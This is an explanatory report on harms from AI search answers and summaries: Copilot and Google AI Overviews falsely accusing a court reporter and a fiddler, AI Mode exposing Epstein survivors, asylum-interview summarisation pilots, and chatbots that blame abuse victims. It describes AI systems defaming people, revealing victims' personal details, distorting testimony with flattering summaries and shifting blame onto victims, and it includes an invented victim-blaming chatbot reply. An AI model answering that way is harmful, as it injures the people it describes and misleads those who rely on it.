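Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials in the German city of Tübingen. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it handled articles from his culture blog, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. The answers presented him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of grieving women, descriptions that came from trials he had covered.

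heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes an answer in which Copilot said that a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau had confessed in court and was ashamed and remorseful. Such details make an accusation more believable, and they may well have been accurate about one of the defendants he had reported on. Copilot added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family. It also gave Bernklau's real address and phone number and offered directions to his home, which is dangerous to attach to a false accusation of child abuse.

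Bernklau's attempts to stop this achieved little. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had made the accusations. The claims disappeared after the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, but they returned a few days later. *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* (Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, 2024) reports that Microsoft did not react to a cease-and-desist letter, and that Bernklau's lawyer warned that a lawsuit would be expensive and could take years to reach court. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a retired journalist whose story matches Bernklau's and reports that his legal action initially failed.

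Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes how, by September 2024, Copilot was answering questions about Bernklau with a prepared statement that he was not guilty. This corrected the error but told everyone who looked him up about the accusation. By November, Bernklau said that Copilot and ChatGPT had blocked his name completely. The block protects him from the accusation but also prevents people from using these tools to find his journalism.

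### A musician confused with another man

Leaders of the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac planned for 19 December 2025 after reading an AI Overview about him. The overview contained false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssaac says AI content may have defamed him*. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that the overview had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name.

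The First Nation apologized publicly. Google's spokesperson said the company uses such mistakes to improve its systems. MacIsaac said at the time that Google had apologized, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), but he says in his later lawsuit that it did not.

MacIsaac filed the suit in Ontario in February 2026 and asked for $1.5 million. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) quotes the suit's main argument, that Google should not have "lesser liability" because software published the statements. He also said he had feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary. He dropped the case on 29 July (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), before any court had tested his claims. The notice gives no reason, so he may have settled, lacked the money to continue or had some other reason.

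It is hard to blame the First Nation's leaders much. They had a responsibility to the people at the concert, and the overview gave them no reason to suspect that it described two different men. A list of ordinary search results might have shown them an article about someone with a different first name or home.

### How a name and an offence get joined

Bernklau's case probably began with bylines. A court report might open like this invented one:

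> By Jonas Rettich. A 47-year-old man admitted on Tuesday that he had assaulted a colleague at a warehouse. He told the court that he was ashamed.

German newspapers often withhold a defendant's name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A search for the reporter Jonas Rettich should return his article about an assault case, but the model then has to answer "Who is Jonas Rettich?" from text that is almost entirely about the defendant. If it doesn't recognize the byline, the answer becomes "Jonas Rettich, 47, admitted assaulting a colleague." Park and colleagues found that models sometimes changed who did what even when retelling a single article. A model has more chances to make that mistake when it combines passages from several pages.

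The computer scientist Simon Thorne, who wrote the Nieman Lab article, blames the training data. Bernklau's name appeared near descriptions of crimes for years, so a model learned to associate his name with the crimes. Thorne considers such errors unavoidable and thinks a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name from his own articles.

Before showing an answer, an AI search system can check whether any page it found states that the named person committed the offence. If none does, it can leave out the accusation, even if the model learned to associate the person with the offence in training. Showing links is no substitute for this check, because the linked pages may be irrelevant. When a writer for The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau, its listed sources included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem.

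Other people are at risk for the same reason as Bernklau. heise online mentions lawyers and judges, whose names also appear in reports of crimes. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal, although he had blown the whistle on wrongdoing at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. According to Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, he started legal action against OpenAI and dropped it because of the cost. A victim who has spoken publicly about an assault could suffer the same error, since her name and the offence appear together in articles about her.

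MacIsaac's case involved a mix-up between two people rather than two roles. Newspapers usually give a person's full name once and then use only the last name. If a search system takes a paragraph from the middle of an article, it may get a last name and a conviction with nothing to identify the person convicted. The model may then attach the conviction to the best-known person with that last name. This is only a guess about what happened to MacIsaac, because Google spoke in general terms about features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

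A system could prevent many such mix-ups by combining two pages about a crime only when they match on full name and at least one other detail, such as age, town or occupation. It would sometimes fail to connect two pages about the same person, but that does much less damage than falsely reporting that someone was convicted.

### How often AI answers about the news go wrong

Nobody has published a rate for false accusations in AI search. The nearest large study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems,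 including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others.

These figures cover news in general. The questions were mostly about events and public figures that many outlets had covered, and a missing source can count as a significant problem even if every fact is right. The companies have also replaced the models since the test. The chance of a serious error in a search for a neighbor's name could therefore differ from the audit's 20%. It could be lower because many such searches find nothing about a crime, or higher if the neighbor has a common name and the web has only a few short articles about them and no reliable biography.

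The result about sources is the most useful here because a reader who wants to check an accusation needs the right page, and nearly a third of the answers had serious sourcing faults.

### Whether the company is responsible for the answer

In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court granted two publishing companies a preliminary injunction against Google. When a user typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and the first source it listed, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

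Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the overview used its own wording and structure and made connections that none of the linked pages made. Google also argued that users could follow the links and check. The court compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it.

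The court also pointed out that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, as Google argued, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. They couldn't sue the websites, because the websites never made the false statement.

Bernklau faced a similar gap when prosecutors could find no human author. The Munich court's reasoning avoids that problem by holding the company that offers the tool responsible. A person whom an overview falsely calls a sex offender should have at least as strong a claim as a publisher, particularly since European data protection law covers people but not companies. But the ruling came from a first-instance court in preliminary proceedings, and it left open whether Google has to check a statement before anyone complains.

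The publishers first complained on 2 February, and Google asked them for more information on 24 February. In the meantime, different overviews had appeared, including one with a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company. A three-week delay might be tolerable for a publisher, but MacIsaac lost a concert within days.

A court in the US state of Georgia was more sympathetic to the developer when the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced a lawsuit for embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The second reason wouldn't help Google in a case like MacIsaac's, where readers believed the overview and acted on it.

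### Anonymity for life

An accurate answer can also do harm. In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 gives people who report a sexual offence lifelong anonymity from the moment of the allegation, even if the police drop the case or a jury acquits the accused. It is a crime to publish anything likely to lead the public to identify the complainant as the alleged victim. The Act specifically mentions her name, address, workplace, place of education and picture. She can give written consent to publication, and a judge can lift the restriction in limited circumstances, for example if the defence needs witnesses to come forward.

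The Act covers communications addressed to the public or a section of it. An AI Overview seems to fit that description, because Google shows it to anyone who types in the same words. A chatbot's reply to one person is harder to classify, although it can do the same damage if a thousand people ask.

The Editors' Code has a matching clause that bars the press from identifying victims of sexual assault, or publishing material likely to identify them, unless it has adequate justification and is legally free to do so. Search companies don't belong to IPSO, so only the law restricts them.

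Both rules cover more than names, to prevent jigsaw identification. Suppose a man called Owen Tarrick owns a garden center in a town of 20,000 people.

- The local newspaper reports that Tarrick will stand trial for sexually assaulting a woman. It gives no information about her.
- A regional radio station leaves out his name but reports that a garden center owner will stand trial for assaulting a 29-year-old employee.
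- The garden center's website shows photographs of its six staff. Two are women, one about 30 and the other near retirement.

The newspaper's report could concern any woman in the town. The radio report could concern any garden center in the region. Together they reduce the possibilities to six people, and the sex and age leave one. A curious neighbor would have to find both reports and realize that they describe the same case. An AI search tool collects pages on the same subject as a matter of routine, so a user who asks what Tarrick did may read:

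> Owen Tarrick will stand trial for sexually assaulting a 29-year-old employee of his garden center.

The sentence is accurate and attributes the act to the man. It omits her name, so a name filter would let it through, but any regular customer could work out who she is.

Newspapers covering the same trial generally name the accused and omit his connection to the complainant, to try to stop readers from identifying her by combining their reports. A search tool can follow the same convention by leaving out her age, job and relationship to him whenever it names him, even if a source gives them. This makes the summary less informative, and sometimes the missing fact is important. For example, an employer who assaults an employee also abuses his position. In such a case the tool can describe the connection and omit his name, unless the user searched for his name.

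### The Epstein files

The release of the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender, exposed victims more directly. The US Justice Department published more than 3 million pages in batches in late 2025 and early 2026, after Congress acted. Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information* reports that faulty redactions hid some predators' names but left several survivors identifiable. According to FindLaw, the department acknowledged that several thousand pages contained survivors' personal information and blamed human errors, technical errors and the limits of its document review software.

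Lawyers for Epstein survivors asked the Justice Department to take down millions of documents it had released. On 26 March 2026, survivors filed a class action against the department and Google in a federal court in California. In the complaint, quoted in CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026), they say the release "outed approximately 100 survivors".

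Claims Journal (2026) reports that, according to the complaint against Google, AI Mode showed a survivor's full name and contact information when someone searched for her name, alone or with a word such as "victim". According to The Standard, the plaintiffs also say that Google kept republishing the details after the government had withdrawn them, and that it refused victims' requests to remove them. Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

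If they are right, AI Mode made the exposure much worse. A name in 3 million pages of public documents is one few people will come across. Once a search engine has indexed the page, anyone who searches for the name can find it. An AI answer then states the connection to Epstein to an employer or new acquaintance who knew nothing about it and had no reason to open a court document.

Removing the original leaves copies on other websites, and blocking particular web addresses would miss new copies. A filter that recognizes survivors' names would catch those copies, but Google would need a list of the survivors, which is itself extremely sensitive. It may be safer to block every AI answer that uses these files to identify someone as a victim, unless she has chosen to speak publicly.

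The Munich judgment only partly supports the plaintiffs, even as an argument. It treats an AI-written answer as the company's own statement, but the case concerned false statements, and the survivors complain about true ones. Google will probably rely on Section 230, a US law that largely protects websites from liability for content that others provide. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers text that a company's own model has written from other people's pages.

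### Declining to answer

The simplest protection would be for AI search to show ordinary links instead of summarizing accusations against private people. Links can also damage a reputation, but each page keeps its context, so a reader can see whether it describes a reporter, a defendant or somebody else with the same name.

This rule would not have protected MacIsaac, who is a public figure. It would also withhold convictions along with rumors. Courts usually announce convictions in public, and someone choosing a sports coach or a lodger may have a legitimate interest in a recent conviction for a sexual offence.

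A better rule would depend on what the pages establish and whether they concern the right person. If a court or a reliable news report records a conviction, and a detail besides the name matches, the tool can report the conviction with the date and the court. It should also check for a successful appeal. If the pages contain only an accusation, the tool should show only links for a private person. For a public figure, it can summarize the accusation if it says who made it and what stage the case has reached. The identity check has to apply to everyone.

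Old cases are more difficult, because many legal systems allow people to leave a conviction behind after some years. In a related dispute over ordinary search results, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in August 2025 that Google had broken federal privacy law by continuing to show certain articles when people searched for an individual's name. A year later the Office asked the Federal Court to enforce its recommendations, according to its *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026). De-listing removes an article from the results for a name but leaves it online. If Google has to de-list an article, its AI answers should not use that article for the same search either, or they would bring back what de-listing had removed.

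The public has no similar interest in learning who a victim is. OpenAI's rule on transforming text the user supplies doesn't permit a model to reveal her identity from pages it finds itself, and a page being online doesn't show that she agreed to it. An AI search tool should leave her identity out unless she has made it public herself.

Even a refusal can reveal a victim's identity. Suppose a user asks whether a particular woman was a victim in a certain case. If the tool answers "No" for most names but "I can't discuss this person" for hers, the user can tell that she was. The tool has to give the same reply for every private person, including those it found nothing about.

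## Summaries of asylum interviews and other testimony used for decisions

Some summaries go to an official who will decide what happens to the person they describe. People who seek asylum in the UK explain in an interview why they fled, and many describe rape or other sexual violence. The transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has tested a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses a language model to condense the transcript for the caseworker who decides the claim. The caseworker still has the full transcript, but the tool saves time mainly by letting her read less of it.

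### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of an AI tool that summarizes interview transcripts. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Caseworkers recorded their own times, and the ministry chose their two offices because they were available, so other offices might save more or less time.

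In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers re-examined a sample of decisions, and a similar share passed whether or not the caseworker had used the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because caseworkers never saw the summaries that specialists had judged faulty. Without the check, at the same error rate, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries given to caseworkers would be inaccurate or incomplete.

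Keeping the check would take time that the 23-minute figure doesn't include. A specialist comparing a summary with a 50-page transcript could easily need more time than the caseworker saves.

Caseworkers liked the tool but had doubts about the content of its summaries. Only 26 of the first 60 users answered the first survey, and the ministry discarded the second because just six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The share who were not fully confident in it was 23%, or about six people if the figure comes from the same survey. In interviews, some users complained that the summaries saved them little time because they didn't show where in the transcript a fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically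 simple.

The Home Office compared outcomes only for the most common nationality and found no significant difference. It published no separate results for claims involving sexual violence, so people outside the ministry cannot tell whether summaries of those interviews were faulty more often.

### Faults that reviewers miss

The 9% also depends on what the specialists noticed. An older study of trial transcripts suggests that reviewers find it particularly hard to agree on omissions. *Adapting Abstractive Summarization to Court Examinations in a Zero-Shot Setting* (Epps, Njoo and colleagues, 2023) used 59 witness examinations from five trials. Lawyers who try to free wrongly convicted prisoners supplied the transcripts.

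The model, BART, is now outdated. It could read only 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the researchers had to cut long examinations into pieces. One of its summaries wrongly placed the whistleblower Edward Snowden in a fight. A current model is unlikely to make that mistake, but Epps and colleagues worried more about small changes to the facts than about absurd errors, which readers catch.

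Two people read each examination and rated its summaries for accuracy and completeness. In all four transcript formats, the raters agreed more about accuracy than about completeness. For completeness, Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of the agreement measure in the Swiss court study, never exceeded 0.31. The raters weren't lawyers and could only answer yes or no, which probably lowered agreement. Still, people agree more easily that a sentence is false than that something important is missing, and the people who checked the asylum summaries had to judge both.

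Two other findings may still apply to newer models. Summaries became more accurate when the researchers replaced the letters Q and A in the transcript with "The Examiner" and "The Witness". Asylum interviews also consist of questions and answers, and a model that confuses the two could attribute the interviewer's suggestion to the applicant. BART also tended to call witnesses "he", even when a lawyer had addressed one as "ma'am". If a woman fled because she is a lesbian and a model's summary called her partner "he", it would remove the basis of her claim.

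### How a dropped detail becomes a contradiction

Few applicants can bring witnesses or documents from the country they left. Caseworkers therefore judge credibility partly by whether an account is detailed and stays consistent across the interviews, written statements and any medical reports. Suppose an applicant says in this invented extract:

> It was around the end of March, I think, about two weeks after they arrested my brother for the protests. Two soldiers took me to the barracks. The commander said this was what happened to the sisters of traitors, and he raped me. They let me go after three days.

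A model might write:

> The applicant was detained on 31 March, after her brother's arrest, and was mistreated in custody.

In one hypothetical case, an asylum seeker says in her interview that she was raped "around the end of March, I think", but the summary gives an exact day and calls the rape mistreatment. Her lawyer later submits a statement that a commander raped her at the beginning of April. The statement is compatible with the transcript, because she gave only a rough date, but it seems to contradict the summary. A caseworker who relies on the summary could conclude that she changed the date and added the rape to strengthen her claim. Summarizers readily cut words such as "around" and "I think" because they seem to carry no information, but here the two accounts agree because of those words.

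The summary also omits the commander's remark. A refugee has to fear persecution for a particular reason, such as political opinion, religion or membership of a social group. The remark connects the rape to her brother's politics, and without it the caseworker may see a crime with no political motive. The drafts for the Rape Crisis archive similarly lost speakers' explanations, but there the result was a worse catalogue.

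Omitting the attacker from a summary also has legal consequences. If soldiers attacked the applicant, the state itself is the danger, but if a neighbor did, the caseworker has to ask whether the police would have protected her. "Was mistreated in custody" at least suggests that officials were responsible, but "was assaulted in March" would not indicate who attacked her.

If a summary leaves out too much, the caseworker may call a second interview about something the applicant has already explained. The applicant then has to describe the rape again. Her second account will differ a little from the first, as most people's would, and the caseworker can read those differences as contradictions. A refusal to summarize, which some of the Swiss court's models gave, would do less harm because the caseworker would have to go back to the transcript.

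### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Campaigners have objected to both the errors and the secrecy. Foxglove, a group that works on technology in public services, called for a halt to the rollout and asked for the ministry's assessment of how the tool affects different groups, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The ministry declined to release it. *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, from the London university SOAS, points out that applicants are not told when caseworkers use the tools on their claims. Applicants can't ask for corrections to a summary if they don't know it exists.

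*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, warns of inaccuracy and misinterpretation when a model summarizes interviews with people whose first language isn't English. This seems likely to matter most when an interpreter chose a mild word for the assault and the model then softened it further. A legal opinion that the group worked on with lawyers stresses that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organizing the existing material, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. A caseworker can rely on a summary without reading the applicant's own words, which an index would direct them to.

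Ministers have replied that a person always decides asylum claims. In March 2026, Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the ministry had piloted the tools and published its evaluation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). In April, an MP asked how the ministry keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Parallel Parliament records Norris's reply that the tool follows the "Human in the Loop" principle and can't be used to decide a claim. An undated answer on Parallel Parliament adds that the ministry had not yet put the tool into operational use.

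The principle prevents the software from rejecting anyone, but a caseworker could still reject someone because of what the software wrote. The Home Office asked about this in 11 interviews, and none of the caseworkers thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of such influence. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they trusted the reviews more, yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they said it was. Caseworkers have training, and deciding an asylum claim is much more serious than choosing between reviews, but the caseworkers' answers still show only that they didn't notice any influence.

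### The missing collision

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a summary changes a person's memory of the original. If it does, that person may be less able to spot a bad summary.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that began by measuring how well AI summarizes a simple event. The researchers used two animated clips of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, nearly identical except that one shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. They gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not say that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Each contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and 60% added things that weren't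 in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

For the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, and 328 remained after attention checks. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers had inserted the wrong sign into the summaries, so the experiment tested one planted error rather than errors the models had made.

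| Summary | Correct about the sign | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% | 5.1 to 1 |
| Misleading | 44.8% | 0.8 to 1 |

The odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were about six times higher after an accurate summary, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. People still remembered other things well, and 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or night.

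Part of the gap may come from the accurate summaries helping people who had forgotten the sign. Separating that help from the harm done by the misleading summary would require a group that read no summary about the sign. People who watched the clip and then read the misleading summary scored 44.8%, which is no better than guessing. SmarterArticles calls this worse than a coin toss, but with roughly 160 people in that group, guessing would often give a score that low.

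Telling study participants that an AI had written a summary didn't protect them from its errors, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). The errors affected them as much as they affected participants who were told a person had written it, and people who trusted AI less were no better protected. A label such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" on an asylum summary would therefore be accurate, but it probably wouldn't protect readers.

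### From a road sign to testimony

The 19 missing collisions are weak evidence of how models summarize transcripts. A model has to recognize a collision in moving images, and it may simply have missed a brief one. In a transcript, an applicant's statement that a commander raped her is already in words. A model can still soften or drop that statement, but there is no reason to expect it to do so 95% of the time.

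The memory result applies better, especially to caseworkers. A caseworker who conducted the interview heard the account once, perhaps weeks ago, and has heard many similar ones since. The Home Office intends the tool partly to help caseworkers refamiliarize themselves with a case, so she reads the summary when her own memory has faded. Timing could make this worse, because she is likely to reread the summary just before she decides. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of an accident and later gave some of them false information. It distorted their answers more when they received it just before the test than right after the slides.

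Applicants lived through the events they describe, whereas the participants had no reason to care about a road sign in a 25-second clip. A wrong summary would presumably be much less likely to change someone's memory of being raped. But memories of the date, the number of soldiers and the order of events are probably easier to change, and caseworkers compare these details. An applicant who reads a faulty summary before an appeal might repeat its error in good faith and then appear to have changed her story.

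### Testimony prepared with a chatbot

Courts in England have already dealt with AI summaries that reached the witness or the judge. In the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), a complainant in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court had used a chatbot to prepare for cross-examination. This came to light when the court ordered a download of their phone, which held a summary of their memories of the night, followed by 24 questions a defense lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The defense doubted that an AI had produced the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that one had.

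The chatbot introduced its summary as a way to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". A summary with that purpose will tend to smooth over gaps and doubts. Earlier experiments suggest that such a conversation can also affect memory. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which people watched a film of an armed robbery and a chatbot then altered their testimony by asking leading questions. *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, reports that subtle false information in a chatbot conversation increased false memories among 180 people. Researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose in both studies, and there is no evidence that the chatbot in the Lewes case told the complainant anything false.

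English law forbids coaching witnesses, because even an honest witness who is coached may unconsciously change the emphasis of their evidence. The trial judge found the documents amounted to coaching, decided a fair trial was impossible and stopped the case. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant's main evidence was a recorded police interview, apparently made years before they used the chatbot, so it could have affected only their answers in cross-examination. A jury could also read everything the chatbot had written, which is rarely possible when a person coaches a witness in private.

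The judges still want witnesses firmly discouraged from using AI in this way. They warned that it can expose a complainant to a more intrusive search of their phone. The Law Gazette reports that they also asked police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to consider regulating AI. The warning is reasonable, but it puts the burden on someone who was frightened of cross-examination and probably did not know that asking a chatbot for help could stop the trial.

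*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes another case, in which a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, one that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The offender had pleaded guilty to wounding or inflicting serious injury, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property. The AI-generated statement drew on what the victim had said, but it read like a lawyer's speech. The sentencing judge noticed this and relied only on facts the victim had given, including that the attacker wore a balaclava. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no criminal case should rely on a statement made this way.

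The officer's prompt misrepresented the victim by making her account harsher, which gave the offender a ground of appeal. That ground failed only because the courts could use the original interview to separate her facts from the rhetoric.

### Links, the original and the speaker's review

Caseworkers in the asylum pilots wanted the interview summaries to include references to the transcript, and the Home Office says it could reconsider leaving them out. It already provides references in a second tool, which summarizes information about applicants' home countries. Users of that tool found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. If each sentence of an interview summary linked to the relevant answer in the transcript, a caseworker could see within seconds that the applicant's words for a date summarized as "31 March" were "around the end of March, I think".

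Links help less with omissions, because an omitted passage has no sentence in the summary that links to it. The tool could also mark the transcript passages that the summary doesn't use. In the invented interview, it would then mark the commander's remark.

Reading the original before deciding is the strongest protection, but it removes much of the time saved. Caseworkers using the country information tool are required to open the full document. For interviews, one workable rule would be to read the full transcript once and use the summary only to find passages again. A caseworker who wants to reject a claim because of an inconsistency should have to quote both passages from the originals. This would have prevented the false contradiction about the rape, and it would add a few minutes to the cases where a mistake does the most damage. *First Impressions* suggests prompting people to reflect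 on how an AI summary affected their decision. This might also help, though people who don't notice the influence may have little to report.

The speaker can catch errors that no official would recognize. According to Dolan and Hill, a proper witness statement requires, among other things, that the witness read the text or hear it read aloud, and sign it as true. An asylum summary can affect the outcome much as a witness statement does, so an applicant should be able to hear it in her own language and correct it before the decision. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for related protections: an independent investigation, remedies for people the tool has already affected, and guidance for caseworkers.

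The memory experiment and the Lewes case both show that reviewing a wrong or flattering summary could influence the applicant's later testimony. The ministry should therefore keep the recording as the authoritative version and let her check the summary against it, preferably with her lawyer. It should also record each correction as an error in the summary, because a caseworker might otherwise count it as another change to her story.

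## Chatbots asked to assess a victim's account

People who have received abusive messages or lived through an assault sometimes ask a chatbot what happened to them, how serious it was and whether it was their fault. Unlike a summary, the answer adds a judgement to their account. Someone who already doubts her own view of an assault has little to check that judgement against, whereas an archivist can check a summary against the recording.

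Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports on an Adelaide University study of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. Among those who had experienced online sexual abuse, 18.7% had told an AI about it, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. The 13.2% excludes friends and family, so those who told a chatbot may also have told someone close to them. But the chatbot may well have been the first to give an opinion on who was responsible.

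### Two studies of the same four chatbots

*Reproduced by the Machine* (Peleg-Koriat et al., 2026) examined whether models repeat rape myths when they answer questions about intimate images shared without consent. The study gave ten short scenarios to Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) reports that the scenarios varied the survivor's involvement, the length of the relationship and the level of exposure. More exposure may make the harm worse, but none of these details changes who shared the image, so none should shift responsibility to the survivor.

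All four models identified the perpetrator as the person mainly to blame, according to a summary on the medical education site Omnicuris. Grok 3's answers were closest to rape myths, particularly in the more complex scenarios, and Gemini's were furthest from them. The summary doesn't give rates, so it is unclear whether Grok blamed the survivor in most of its answers or only in a few.

Claude often declined to respond to the scenarios with the most exposure. That makes it hard to rank, because a model that skips the scenarios most likely to lead it to blame the victim can look better than it is. A survivor who gets no answer may also conclude that her experience is too shameful to discuss.

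In July 2026, the Israeli news site ynet covered a separate study that also tested Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude and also found that Grok blamed victims most. *נפגעת מינית? יש צ'אטבוטים שעלולים להאשים אותך* (Kahan, 2026) reports that Michal Dolev-Cohen of Oranim College led the study, which concerns the online sexual abuse of teenagers and appeared in a different journal, *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Dolev-Cohen kept the description of the abuse identical and changed the background, such as how close the girl's family was or the social norms around her.

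All four models recognized the abuse, but Grok put heavy responsibility on the girl, gave the offender's responsibility the least weight and changed its answers most when her family background changed. GPT assigned her some responsibility, though less than Grok. Claude and Gemini consistently assigned her the least and held the offender fully responsible, whatever her family was like.

GPT was also the only model to suggest that the situation might resolve itself without outside help, especially when the girl had a supportive family. A girl's family affects what help she needs and whom she can tell, but not who is responsible, and even a supportive family can't make an offender stop.

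Kahan attributes the differences to how companies use human feedback to correct what their models learned from the internet. This is plausible, but a comparison of answers can't establish it. The rankings are also a poor basis for choosing a chatbot, since the companies have replaced the models that Peleg-Koriat and colleagues tested.

### Blame in an answer that has the facts right

A test that asked only whether the model recognized the abuse would have passed all four chatbots in both studies. The blame was in the rest of the answer. Suppose that a woman writes this invented message:

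> I'm 31. Last year I sent my boyfriend, Ruben, two intimate photos. I never asked him to delete them. In May we argued, I called him pathetic and I left him. A week later both photos appeared in his cycling club's group chat, sent from his account. I never agreed to that. He says a friend took his phone. How serious is this, and was it my fault?

A chatbot might answer:

> This is a serious violation of your privacy, and Ruben was wrong to share the photos. At the same time, you chose to send them, you never asked him to delete them, and you insulted him before you left. You were both hurt, and things got out of hand. Next time, it would be safer not to send photos that you wouldn't want others to see.

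The second sentence takes every fact from her message, but together the facts read like a list of her mistakes. *The impact of the #MeToo movement on language at court*, which examines judicial opinions, cites studies in which readers were more likely to see a victim as partly responsible when reports emphasized her behavior. Adair and Senn (2026) point out in *The Role of Rape Myth Acceptance, Situational Context, and Gender* that victims of image-based sexual abuse often face such blame already.

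Leaving out all her choices would be a mistake, because some of them matter. She sent Ruben the photos, which explains how he came to have them. The argument also matters, mainly because it gives him a possible motive, but the chatbot used it as a reason to blame her.

The reply "You were both hurt, and things got out of hand" treats a private insult and the posting of two photos to a whole club as parts of the same quarrel. It also leaves out whoever posted the photos, and newsroom guides warn against this kind of wording. Most quarrels between friends do have two sides, so a model that has learned to be even-handed about them could easily write this.

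A larger experiment suggests that models often fail to recognize controlling behavior when the controlling person presents himself as the injured one. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) sent seven models a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for help writing a letter that apologizes for refusing, takes all the blame and promises to comply. The researchers wrote the message in nine languages and varied the boyfriend's reason for wanting to track her. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never produced the letter. The other five models avoided giving in to him in 45% of their answers when his only reason was love, and in 67% when he said he wanted to keep her safe. The figure was also 45% when he said that a former girlfriend had cheated on him, though that gives him no right to know where his current girlfriend is.

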